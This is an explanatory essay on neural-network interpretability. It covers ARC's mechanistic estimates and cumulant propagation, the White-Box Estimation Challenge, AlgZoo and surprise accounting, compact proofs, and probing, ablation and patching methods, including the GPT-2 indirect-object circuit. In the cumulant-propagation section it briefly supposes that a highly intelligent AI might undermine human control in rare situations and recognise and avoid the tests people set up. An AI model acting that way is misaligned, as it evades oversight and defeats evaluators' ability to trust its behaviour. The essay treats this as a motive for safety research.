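A short description may also leave the computation unexplained. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on sums that a computer can generate, so a short program and its seed are enough to reproduce every weight. Yet nobody could learn from reading that program that the trained network adds using sines and cosines. Lillicrap and Kording can accept this because they claim only that compactness is necessary. The short description must therefore explain how the network computes, rather than how to produce the network.

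Thompson disputes that compactness is necessary, because people's sense of what is intelligible changes as they acquire new tools and concepts. The true explanation of a phenomenon may also be complicated, in which case a preference for simple theories could lead scientists away from it. Lillicrap and Kording partly allow for this, writing that compactness has been necessary "so far" and that superhuman AI might understand networks that people cannot.

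The disagreement depends on what the description is for. Lillicrap and Kording want a description that could itself play Go or recognise a balloon, so it must contain the facts that the task requires. But someone can understand how a dictionary is organised and how to look up a word without knowing all the words in it. Similarly, a short account might explain how a network stores and retrieves facts about balloons while leaving out most of those facts. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that we could find a short replacement for a capable network, but a weaker reason to doubt that we could find a short explanation of how it works.

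### Parts and what they do

Philosophers call an explanation mechanistic if it identifies the parts of a system, what they do, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. According to Williams and colleagues, researchers who look for mechanisms in networks ultimately want this kind of explanation. A description of regularities can be accurate without being a mechanistic explanation. An account of the causes also shows where to intervene to get a different result.

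We can look for causes at more than one level. In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three: what a system computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza is about the procedure.

Williams and colleagues describe a different kind of level, in which each part of a mechanism contains a smaller mechanism. One can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in a larger process, or explain the firing itself in terms of ion channels. They argue that no level is the only real one, and that researchers should not assume a network has a single correct division into parts. Controlling a network's outputs may require a different division from detecting deception.

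The philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan argued in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that adding details to a causal explanation makes it more complete only if they are relevant to the phenomenon. On this view, a complete list of a network's weights is not necessarily the best explanation. For the XOR network, for example, such a list puts the hidden units in an order, but it makes no difference which one comes first.

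Applying this rule requires saying exactly what needs explaining. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack, Craver and colleagues, treats the question in its title as ill-posed because it doesn't specify what about the visual system needs explaining. A deep network might help explain how people recognise objects but not how they see colour. Even for one phenomenon, a model usually supplies only part of the explanation.

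A correct causal account could still be too complicated for anyone to follow. Colaço and colleagues cite Craver and Kaplan for the view that a model can explain something even if people barely understand the model. For Thompson, too, an explanation is good or bad because of how it relates to the phenomenon, while understanding is something a person achieves. Thompson quotes Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding is often impossible to tell from the pleasure of misunderstanding, so feeling that one understands is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good or whether one has understood it.

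Chirimuuta argues that scientists often gain understanding from inaccurate models. For nearly three decades, researchers decoded intended arm movements from the motor cortex with a simple method. It assumed that each neuron's firing varies as the cosine of the angle between the intended direction and the direction for which that neuron fires most, and that these peak directions are spread evenly across neurons. Neuroscientists now think both assumptions are false. The method was still easy to understand and surprisingly useful, partly because the brain compensates for some of the method's errors when a person uses it in real time. Later decoders predicted movements better but were harder to understand.

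Thompson would reply that one can fully understand an incorrect theory. The researchers understood their method, but that does not mean they understood the motor cortex. With an artificial network, there is less reason to settle for a false but helpful model, because anyone can check the model against every activation.

### Being able to build or change it

Engineers sometimes judge understanding by what it enables a person to do, and Thompson mentions "being able to build" as one definition that supporters of network models might adopt. Building has to mean setting the weights by hand, because otherwise any student who trained a network by running a hundred lines of code would count as understanding it. The network that GPT-6 Astra wrote weight by weight to play Breakout is an example.

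Repair is another test. Someone who understands a network that makes a particular mistake should be able to find the weights responsible, change them, and predict what else will change. The prediction matters because further training may also remove the mistake without anyone learning what caused it. Lillicrap and Kording mention a milder case of repair without understanding, in which engineers look at the distribution of a network's activations to see why its training has stalled. This helps them fix the training, but they learn little from it about how the finished network computes.

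On the other hand, astronomers understand a good deal about why stars shine but cannot build or repair one, so understanding something does not, in general, require being able to build it. Requiring this is fairer for artificial networks, because anyone with a copy can change any weight. If someone claims to understand a network but cannot predict the effect of a simple change, we can reasonably doubt the claim.

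Researchers' skill with networks is also the best reason to reject the idea that networks are mysterious. In *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, Yarkoni called it surprising that researchers say they understand so little about what networks learn, because many of them clearly understand an enormous amount about the systems they study. He also found the claim troubling, because if it were true, we would have little reason to expect that we will ever understand networks.

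Yarkoni is right that understanding comes in degrees, and that people who design networks and diagnose their failures know a lot about them. Lillicrap and Kording would agree, but they would say most of this knowledge is about the code and the training. They would still want to know how a trained network chooses one Go move over another, and someone can be good at training networks without knowing that. All three still give similar advice. Yarkoni recommends concentrating on architectures and algorithms instead of the information that networks represent, and Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how networks learn.

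### Testing the standards on the XOR network

The standards can disagree even about the XOR network that counts its inputs. Suppose that four people each know one thing about it:

| What the person knows | Can predict new cases without running it? | Has a simpler model? | Has a short description? | Has a causal account? | Can change it on purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It outputs 1 when exactly one input is on | Only the four XOR cases | Only for those cases | Yes | No | No |
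| The output rises with the sum of the inputs from 0 to 1, then falls at the same rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The nine numbers and the layout | No | No | Yes | In part | By trial and error |
| h₁ adds the inputs, h₂ measures how far the sum exceeds 1, and the output is h₁ − 2h₂ | Yes | Hardly, since it leaves out almost nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four descriptions are short, so shortness does not distinguish between them. The person with the nine numbers knows every part and connection, but not what the parts do.

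For the last column, each person has to make the network compute "or", which is 1 if at least one input is on, by changing a single weight. The person who knows what the parts do can reason that when both inputs are on, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so subtracting h₂ once instead of twice gives the required 1. This means changing the −2 weight to −1. The person who knows how the output rises and falls can see that it should now stay level after the sum reaches 1, but doesn't know which weight to change. The person with the nine numbers can try one change after another and run the network each time.

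The description of how the output rises and falls is also true of a network with different parts. If we replace h₁ with two units that each have its incoming weights and bias, and give each an outgoing weight of ½, the new network gives the same output as the original for every input. But holding one of the new units at 0 lowers the output for (0, 1) to ½, while holding h₁ at 0 in the original network lowers it to 0. Someone who only wants to predict the outputs can ignore this difference, but a causal account has to include it, and recording the outputs of the two intact networks can't reveal it.

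## Can we predict what a network will do without running it?

Feynman's criterion is that one can predict a result without solving the full problem. We can turn this into an exact test for a network by choosing a number to predict, such as the average output over random inputs, and a baseline method to beat. The obvious baseline is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results.

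### An average worked out by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and no biases:

h₁ = max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We can then calculate the average output in three steps.

1. A weighted sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights. The total 3x₁ + 4x₂ therefore has variance 9 + 16 = 25 and standard deviation 5. The total for h₂ is just x₁, with standard deviation 1.
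2. The ReLU turns the negative half of the bell curve into zeros. The mean of the result is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), which is about 1.99 for h₁ and 0.40 for h₂.
3. Means add up even when the quantities are correlated, so the mean of y is (5 − 2)/√(2π), or about 1.20.

This doesn't require running the network. Estimating the average output by sampling would take many runs, because the output has a standard deviation of about 2.5. The average of 100 runs is typically off by 0.25, and reducing the typical error to 0.01 takes about 63,000 runs.

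The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to check whether powerful AI systems are safe, proposes to count such calculations as explanations. According to ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026), explaining a trained network means giving a mechanistic estimate of its loss, the measure of error that training lowers. In its examples, ARC estimates accuracy, which is closely related. An estimate is mechanistic if it is deduced from the network's structure rather than generalised from a sample of individual runs.

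A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. For example, one could guess that a network choosing between ten answers has an accuracy of 10% without looking at its weights. ARC therefore compares mechanistic estimates with sampling by their mean squared error for a given amount of computation. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic procedure can always do at least as well as sampling on this measure if it is given suitable advice about the network.

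The hand calculation was easy because the totals going into the hidden units were exactly Gaussian, but the totals one layer later are not. Suppose y feeds into another ReLU unit, and we want the mean of max(0, y). A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as y would give 1.71, but the true answer is 1.42. The two differ because the distribution of y is lopsided, with a long tail of large positive values that its mean and variance do not describe.

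### Carrying a distribution through the layers

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents cumulant propagation, a method for estimating the average output of a particular network from its weights, without running it. The paper applies the method to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The networks' weights were random and untrained.

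Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, in single units and jointly across several. For a Gaussian, or bell curve, all cumulants from the third order up are zero, so these higher cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. In the small example, the standard correction for the third cumulant of y lowers the estimate from 1.71 to 1.61, which is still well above 1.42 because the example has only two hidden units. In a wide layer, each total adds up hundreds of terms, which usually brings it much closer to a Gaussian.

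The method works as follows.

1. Choose the highest order of cumulant to track, K. Start from the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. At each set of weights, update the cumulants exactly. For the covariances of the new totals Z in terms of the old activations X, the rule is Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) = Σ WᵢₐWⱼᵦ Cov(Xₐ, Xᵦ), summed over all a and b. The first step of the hand calculation, 3² + 4² = 25, is a case of this rule. Third-order cumulants need three copies of the weights, and so on.
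3. At each ReLU, update the cumulants approximately. Wu and colleagues write the ReLU as a sum of polynomials of increasing degree, called a Hermite expansion, and keep only the terms that matter most.
4. At the last layer, read off the means.

The approximation in the third step works because two different units in a wide random network typically have a covariance of only about 1/√n, where n is the number of units in a layer. The formula for their covariance after the ReLU contains powers of this small number, so the later terms are small enough to drop. But a unit's covariance with itself does not shrink as n grows, and dropping terms there would ruin the estimate. Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate, more accurate calculation for cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once. When K is odd, they also track one extra number that summarises the next order. Without these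 two adjustments, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

With them, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ for a fixed number of layers. For a typical error of ε, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² operations in total. The basic version of cumulant propagation needs the same number, up to a constant factor. A version that stores the cumulants more compactly needs only about n/ε², which is fewer by a factor of n. The proofs assume a fixed depth, independent Gaussian weights and a polynomial activation function. The ReLU is not a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues expect they could extend the proofs. The faster version also requires the target error to shrink at least as fast as 1/n.

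Wu and colleagues ran each ReLU network on about 17 billion random inputs to find the right answers. At a width of 256 and with 4 hidden layers, the compact versions had between 10 and 100 times less error than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With 2 hidden layers, they had about 1,000 times less error. With 8, they began to have more error than sampling when K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width, so a deeper network would also have to be wider to keep the error the same.

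Cumulant propagation did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a total exceeds 3, then estimated how often it does. With enough computation for 5,695 runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695, because the event will probably never occur in the sample. With a similar amount of computation, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that. ARC cares most about this use because it would like to know whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Such a system might recognise and avoid the situations people set up to test it.

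These figures count only arithmetic operations, and the current code spends most of its running time on other things. More importantly, the figures are for random networks, which have not learned anything. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees stop applying once the weights are no longer random. They suggest splitting a trained network's weights into a structured part, selected by training, and a random remainder. Finding the structured part will probably require a record of the training. If so, the weights are enough to predict a random network efficiently but not a trained one, even though they determine the behaviour of both.

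### A contest between reading and running

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest for better estimates. Contestants submit a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the mean activation of each unit in the last layer. According to AIcrowd, the score is the mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget used. That fraction has a lower limit so that inaccurate programs cannot win by using very little compute. Any method is allowed, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

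Phase 1 ran over the summer and used networks with 32 layers of 256 units each, far deeper than those on which Wu and colleagues had succeeded. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One team reports in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that it entered with an analytic estimator and ended with a sampler that scored 23 times better.

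*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of the published methods by the contestant jamesrahenry, gives a fairly clear account of why depth was so damaging. When an analytic method gets the mean slightly wrong at one layer, the next layer passes the error on at about full size, so errors accumulate over 32 layers. The gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32, where the method also became unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. Better programming would not have solved the problem. One team replaced every approximation in the standard analytic method with the true value, which it knew from a very large number of runs, and found that even this version would have placed only about fifth.

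The successful samplers used the network's structure as well as runs. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, so one can average over the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Two teams independently chose the same set of 66,048 directions, spread very evenly over the sphere of possible inputs. Another team used a quick analytic pass through the weights to sort units into almost always off, almost always on, and in between, then used its samples on the last group. The success of these methods is therefore poor evidence that the structure is useless for prediction. It does show that, at this depth, nobody who published a method could predict the average accurately enough from the structure alone.

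For Phase 2, ARC and AIcrowd changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 units each to make cumulant methods more competitive. In jamesrahenry's measurements, sampling overtakes analytic methods at a depth of about 24 layers when the width is 64 and more than 48 when the width is 1,024, so the new networks were well within the range where analytic methods do better.

The published Phase 2 results support this. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an estimator that scored about 200 times better than pure sampling and ranked tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard on 10 September 2026. It tracks the third cumulants, which at this width form an array of about a billion numbers. The published algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the computing budget. 504aldo brought it within budget partly by using the fact that the ReLU step depends on only two parts of the array: each unit's lopsidedness,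 and a table with one number for each ordered pair of units. 504aldo then roughly halved the error, with almost no extra computation, by approximating part of the fourth cumulants as a multiple of the covariances, with one fitted multiplier per layer. 504aldo does not know why this approximation works.

Submissions closed on 17 October, and the prizes depend on a re-run of each team's chosen program on new networks, not on the September leaderboard. When 504aldo wrote, the top teams had not published their methods, and 504aldo could not work them out. The claim that a mechanistic method can far outdo plain sampling on wide networks of moderate depth is therefore safer than the claim that the best possible method is mechanistic.

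### Three networks that learned to find the second-largest number

AlgZoo, the collection in which ARC set out its proposal, contains tiny trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC spent most of its effort on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers, one at a time, and report the position of the second-largest. At each step, every hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the new number and the previous activations of all the hidden units, then applies a ReLU.

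The smallest of them has two hidden units and ten weights, and it reads two numbers, a and then b. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. ARC's analysis led it to a hand-built version that is always right:

After reading a: h₁ = max(0, a) and h₂ = max(0, −a), so h₁ − h₂ = a.

After reading b: h₁ = max(0, b − a) and h₂ = max(0, a − b).

Score for the first position: h₁ − h₂ = b − a. Score for the second position: h₂ − h₁ = a − b.

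If b is larger, the first position gets the higher score, and a is indeed the second-largest.

The trained network does nearly the same thing, but gets about 1 pair in 13,000 wrong. To explain this figure, ARC divided the plane of possible pairs (a, b) into six regions, within each of which the network is linear. In every region, the score for the second position minus the score for the first is pa − qb, where p and q are positive numbers that vary by region. If p and q were always equal, the network would never make a mistake. In four regions they differ, but in a direction that cannot change the answer. In the other two they agree to within about 1 part in 2,048. This mismatch tilts the line at which the network changes its answer slightly away from the line a = b, and the network is wrong only for pairs in the thin wedge between the two lines. The wedge takes up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of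 the plane, or 1 part in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured. This estimate took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to produce one.

An accurate estimate could still be lucky, or leave most of the network's success unexplained. ARC's stricter test, surprise accounting, is meant to rule this out. It measures surprise in bits, where an event with a chance of 1 in 2ᵏ carries k bits. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024 and so carries 10 bits. If one coin in 16 has two heads, learning that this coin is one of them carries 4 bits, and the ten heads are then no surprise. This explanation reduces the total surprise from 10 bits to 4, but an explanation as unlikely as the ten heads themselves would not reduce it.

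For a network, one adds up the surprise of every fact that the explanation takes from the weights, and then the surprise that remains in the network's accuracy once those facts are known. The ten-weight network comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights, and for whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of p and q is larger in each of the four harmless regions
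- 22 bits for the close match between p and q in the other two regions, at 11 bits each, since 2¹¹ = 2,048
- almost nothing for the accuracy itself, because the calculation is nearly exact.

ARC compares this total with the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, also in bits. If training picked out a network as one in 2⁴⁰, there are 40 bits of surprising success to explain. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the explanation takes no more bits than the selection. It considers the match plausible here because it probably took selection to make p and q so nearly equal. But ARC does not measure the selection independently, so 40 bits being about right is an informed guess. The number of bits needed to store the weights gives only a loose upper limit on the selection, since ten 32-bit weights would take 320 bits.

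The same region-by-region method fails for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. Checking them all would soon take more bits than the weights contain, and more computation than sampling. For the network with 32 weights, which reads three numbers, ARC avoided this by finding approximate symmetries, so that one check could cover several regions. ARC roughly matched sampling this way, and thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure.

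| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built network | ARC's estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but 1 in 13,000 | 100% | Far more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | About equal |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with more hidden units | No competitive estimate |

ARC worked out what some of the 16 hidden units do in the network with 432 weights. One unit stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest. A second stores how far the latest number exceeds that maximum, or zero if it doesn't. Three more units build on these two. One stores how far the largest number so far exceeds the latest. The other two store what ARC calls leave-one-out maxima, each minus the latest number. A leave-one-out maximum is the largest number seen when one particular earlier position is ignored. These maxima help with the task because ignoring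 a position changes the maximum only if that position held the largest number, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network with 22 hidden units that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time.

Yet ARC does not consider the trained network explained. Most of the other 11 units are more densely connected, and ARC could not match most of the network's units to those of its hand-built network. Even its descriptions of the five units it could interpret are approximate, and the errors grow as the units get more complicated. These findings are not enough to predict the 95.3% figure. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to produce an estimate that merely matched sampling on this network.

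Readers who took up AlgZoo's challenge soon got further. One described the activations of four units quite accurately with a linear formula that uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the hidden activations follow a spiral over time, and that the final angle indicates the position to report, with a smaller correction that depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. People who study networks usually hope for descriptions like these. The readers obtained them largely by watching the network run, whereas an estimate in ARC's sense would have to deduce the same patterns from the weights.

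### Why a short proof takes more understanding than a long one

A proof that a network's accuracy is at least some figure is similar to a mechanistic estimate but stricter. Such a proof always exists if the number of possible inputs is finite. For the network that adds modulo 113, one can run all 12,769 pairs and count the right answers, which proves the exact accuracy without any understanding of how the network adds.

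Making the proof shorter requires a fact about the network's workings that holds for many inputs at once. For example, ARC's hand-built network for two numbers has infinitely many possible input pairs, so nobody could check them one by one, but the short calculation that turns the activations into max(0, b − a) and max(0, a − b) covers them all. A proof indicates understanding if it is short and also gives a figure close to the true accuracy. Shortness alone is not enough, because one can prove that a network is right at least 0% of the time without looking at it.

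Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to report the largest of several numbers, and compared about a hundred ways of proving a lower limit on accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more knowledge of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter limits. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that fitted no pattern. Proofs must be valid even if these weights cause the largest error they could, and over several steps these worst-case errors compound until the guaranteed accuracy is far below the real accuracy.

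Cumulant propagation instead drops the leftover terms on the assumption that they are small, without proving this for each network. Its estimates are much more accurate than the figures from a worst-case proof, but they carry no guarantee. Someone who wants to know a network's typical performance will usually prefer the estimate. If an adversary may have chosen the weights, or training may have made the leftover terms add up rather than cancel, that assumption is unreliable and only the proof is still safe.

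### An explanation that nobody can read

One objection is that a number is not an explanation, and the calculation behind it may mean nothing to a person. ARC partly accepts this, describing its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability". Nobody could learn how a network works by reading a billion third-order cumulants. Cumulant propagation also doesn't meet Feynman's criterion, because it replaces one long calculation with another.

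A single average also gives little information about which function a network computes. The network in the hand calculation has a mean output of 3/√(2π), or about 1.20, and so does a network with one hidden unit that outputs max(0, 3x₁), so the mean alone cannot tell them apart. The derivation does distinguish them because it uses different weights for each, so any understanding must lie in the derivation. A second number can also distinguish them, such as the mean output when x₁ is negative, which is zero for the second network but not for the first.

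The contest shows that scores can improve without better understanding. In Phase 1, two teams found that multiplying the standard analytic estimate by about 0.992 cut its error to a third. They found the constant by trial and error, and nobody has been able to derive it. In Phase 2, a contestant who had copied 504aldo's program improved its score by about 3.5% by changing one line that controls how the code splits up matrix multiplications. The arithmetic took less compute, but the estimates were only as accurate as before. Anthropic's Claude wrote every line of the original program under 504aldo's direction, so a contestant can produce an estimator without understanding it in detail.

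ARC's definition excludes constants fitted to the results of runs, because they aren't deduced from the weights, but the contest's scoring allows them. Surprise accounting is the better safeguard because it penalizes every unexplained coincidence, but so far ARC has completed it only for very small networks.

How much the objection matters depends on the purpose. For deciding whether to use a system that might do something catastrophic once in a billion cases, a trustworthy estimate of that probability would be more useful than a readable explanation that could not supply one. Wu and colleagues can also calculate how their estimate changes with each weight, and so adjust the weights to make a rare event rarer without ever having seen it happen. But someone who wants to know why the network would act catastrophically, or whether a similar network would too, needs something that a person can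 understand and apply to a new case.

Cumulant propagation offers some understanding of this kind, but it concerns wide random networks in general. Units in such networks are nearly Gaussian and only weakly related, and the departures from this shrink with width in a known way. A person can learn this in an afternoon and use it to predict where the method will fail. There may be little else to learn about a random network, since training has not put any mechanism in it. Training can add mechanisms, but the trained network with 432 weights shows that being able to read the parts is not a substitute for estimating accuracy. ARC understood enough about that network's method to build a more accurate one by hand, but still could not tell from the weights why the original is right 95.3% of the time instead of 90% or 99%.

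## Which experiments can show how a network computes?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience analyses to a machine that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I. They simulated the state of all 3,510 transistors while the processor started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the transistors as neurons and the games as an animal's behaviours.

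An engineer would explain that the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using an arithmetic unit and a few small stores called registers. The analyses produced nothing close to this explanation. When Jonas and Kording removed single transistors, 1,565 removals had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games. Some removals stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. The transistors involved do simple jobs, like part of an addition, for any program that needs them, so this result doesn't show that they are specific to that game.

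Neuroscientists also measure a neuron's tuning, which is how its firing varies with some property of the world. Jonas and Kording measured how often each transistor switched on at different brightnesses of the last pixel displayed. A few were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five they show have no direct connection with it. The tuning probably arose because both brightness and transistor activity changed between stages of a game.

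This result is partly due to the games, since each uses many of the processor's functions at once. Jonas and Kording think they might have learned more from removing transistors if the processor had been repeating a single operation. A neural network also differs from a processor in many ways. Still, the experiment shows that someone can record everything, remove parts one at a time, and end up with true statements that do not explain the computation.

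*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the methods for studying artificial networks into those that only observe a network and those that intervene on it. Jonas and Kording used both kinds, observing when they measured tuning and intervening when they removed transistors. Both kinds have stronger versions than the ones they used.

### Reading a variable from the activations

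A probe extends the idea of tuning from one unit to many. The researcher picks a variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and records a layer's activations for many labelled sentences. The researcher then trains a simple model, often just a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the label, and scores it by its accuracy on new sentences.

A high probe score shows that the layer contains the information in a form the probe can extract. One precaution is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it does almost as well on those, its success on the real labels may come from the probe's capacity to learn.

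A probe can score perfectly on information that the network does not use. The XOR network from earlier has hidden units h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. No probe can recover x₁ from h₁ and h₂, because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activations. If we add a third hidden unit, h₃ = max(0, x₁), with an outgoing weight of 0, a probe can read x₁ from h₃ every time, but h₃ has no effect on the output.

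This also happens in trained networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models encoded linguistic properties that they did not need for their task, and others in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model used the information. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected.

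### Removing a part

Ablation means replacing a part's activation with a value that carries less information about the input, or none, and measuring how much performance falls. The result depends on the replacement value, which is commonly zero, the part's average over some set of inputs, or its value on another input. The table shows what happens to the XOR network when each kind of value replaces h₂, whose average over the four inputs is 0.25.

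| Input | Normal output | h₂ set to 0 | h₂ set to its average | h₂ taken from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

h₂ seems to matter only when both inputs are on if we replace it with zero, but on every input except (1, 1) if we replace it with its value from (1, 1). All three columns are correct, but each compares h₂ with a different replacement.

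*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains how the choice of replacement value affects what an experiment on a language model can show. Setting an activation to zero also removes information that is the same for every input, which later parts of the network may rely on. Replacing the activation with an average, or with its value on a similar sentence, removes only the information that varies. A researcher can therefore use zeros to study how a model predicts that the next word should be a name. Averages over sentences that all end in a name are better for studying how it predicts which name.

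Ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance. Hu and colleagues describe a brain region in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing it disrupts singing immediately, but birds that permanently lose it soon recover their song. Sudden silencing also disturbs downstream regions, so its effect does not show what the silenced region does on its own.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Activation patching takes the replacement from a run on another, carefully chosen input. The researcher runs the network on a clean input and on a corrupted one, which differs in some crucial detail. In one version of the experiment, the network then runs on the corrupted input again with one activation copied from the clean run. A common score is the share of the lost performance that this restores:

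(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the clean run scores 4, the corrupted run 0 and the patched run 3, patching has restored 75% of the lost score. One can also copy a corrupted activation into the clean run and measure how much the score drops.

Corrupting part of a network in a normal run and restoring that part in a corrupted run can give opposite results. Suppose either of two parts is enough to produce the right answer. Corrupting one does no harm because the other still works, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. If the network needs both parts, corrupting one destroys the answer and restoring only one does not help. A researcher who tries only one of these experiments can miss a part that the network uses.

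Patching with real activations avoids arbitrary values, but it can still create a combination that never occurs naturally. Patching h₂ from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) makes both hidden units equal 1. No input to the XOR network can produce this pair, since h₂ is always 0 when h₁ is 1. The resulting output, −1, reveals the weight on h₂, but the network never produces this output when it solves XOR.

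### How GPT-2 small finds the missing name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, performs indirect-object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". One way to do this is to list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

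Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. Over more than 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 means that the model assigns the correct name about 35 times the probability of the other.

The explanation is about attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. At each position, a head produces a query and compares it with a key from each earlier position. The better the match, the more the head copies from that position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

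To find the heads involved, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They introduced path patching, which replaces a head's activation only along chosen routes through the network. The replacements came from sentences with three different names, where no name repeats. They first patched the direct route from each head to the output, which left out any effect the head has through other heads. Having found the heads that affect the output directly, they looked for the heads that affect those, and so on. They arrived at a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups:

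| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | At the word after the first "John", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | Send the same signal, using what the previous-token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
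| Name movers | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they read |
| Backup name movers | Mostly take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over their role. Because of this effect, called self-repair, a small drop after an ablation does not show that the ablated part was unimportant in the intact network. Wang and colleagues suspect that self-repair results from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Hu and colleagues add that the amount of self-repair varies between inputs, so a fixed factor cannot correct for it.

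Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to work out how to make the model fail. If GPT-2 small identifies the subject as the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. When they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the share of cases in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the share was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

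### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also defined three criteria for judging a circuit. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the activations of all heads outside the circuit with averages over the three-name sentences. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model and C the circuit.

**Faithfulness** means that the circuit C performs like the model M, so the difference between their scores, |F(M) − F(C)|, should be small. The difference was 0.46 and the model scored 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

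**Completeness** means that the circuit includes everything the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. If we remove that sub-circuit from both the circuit and the model, the circuit is empty, but the model still works. To test completeness, we therefore remove the same set of heads K from the circuit and the model and compare what remains. For every choice of K, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.

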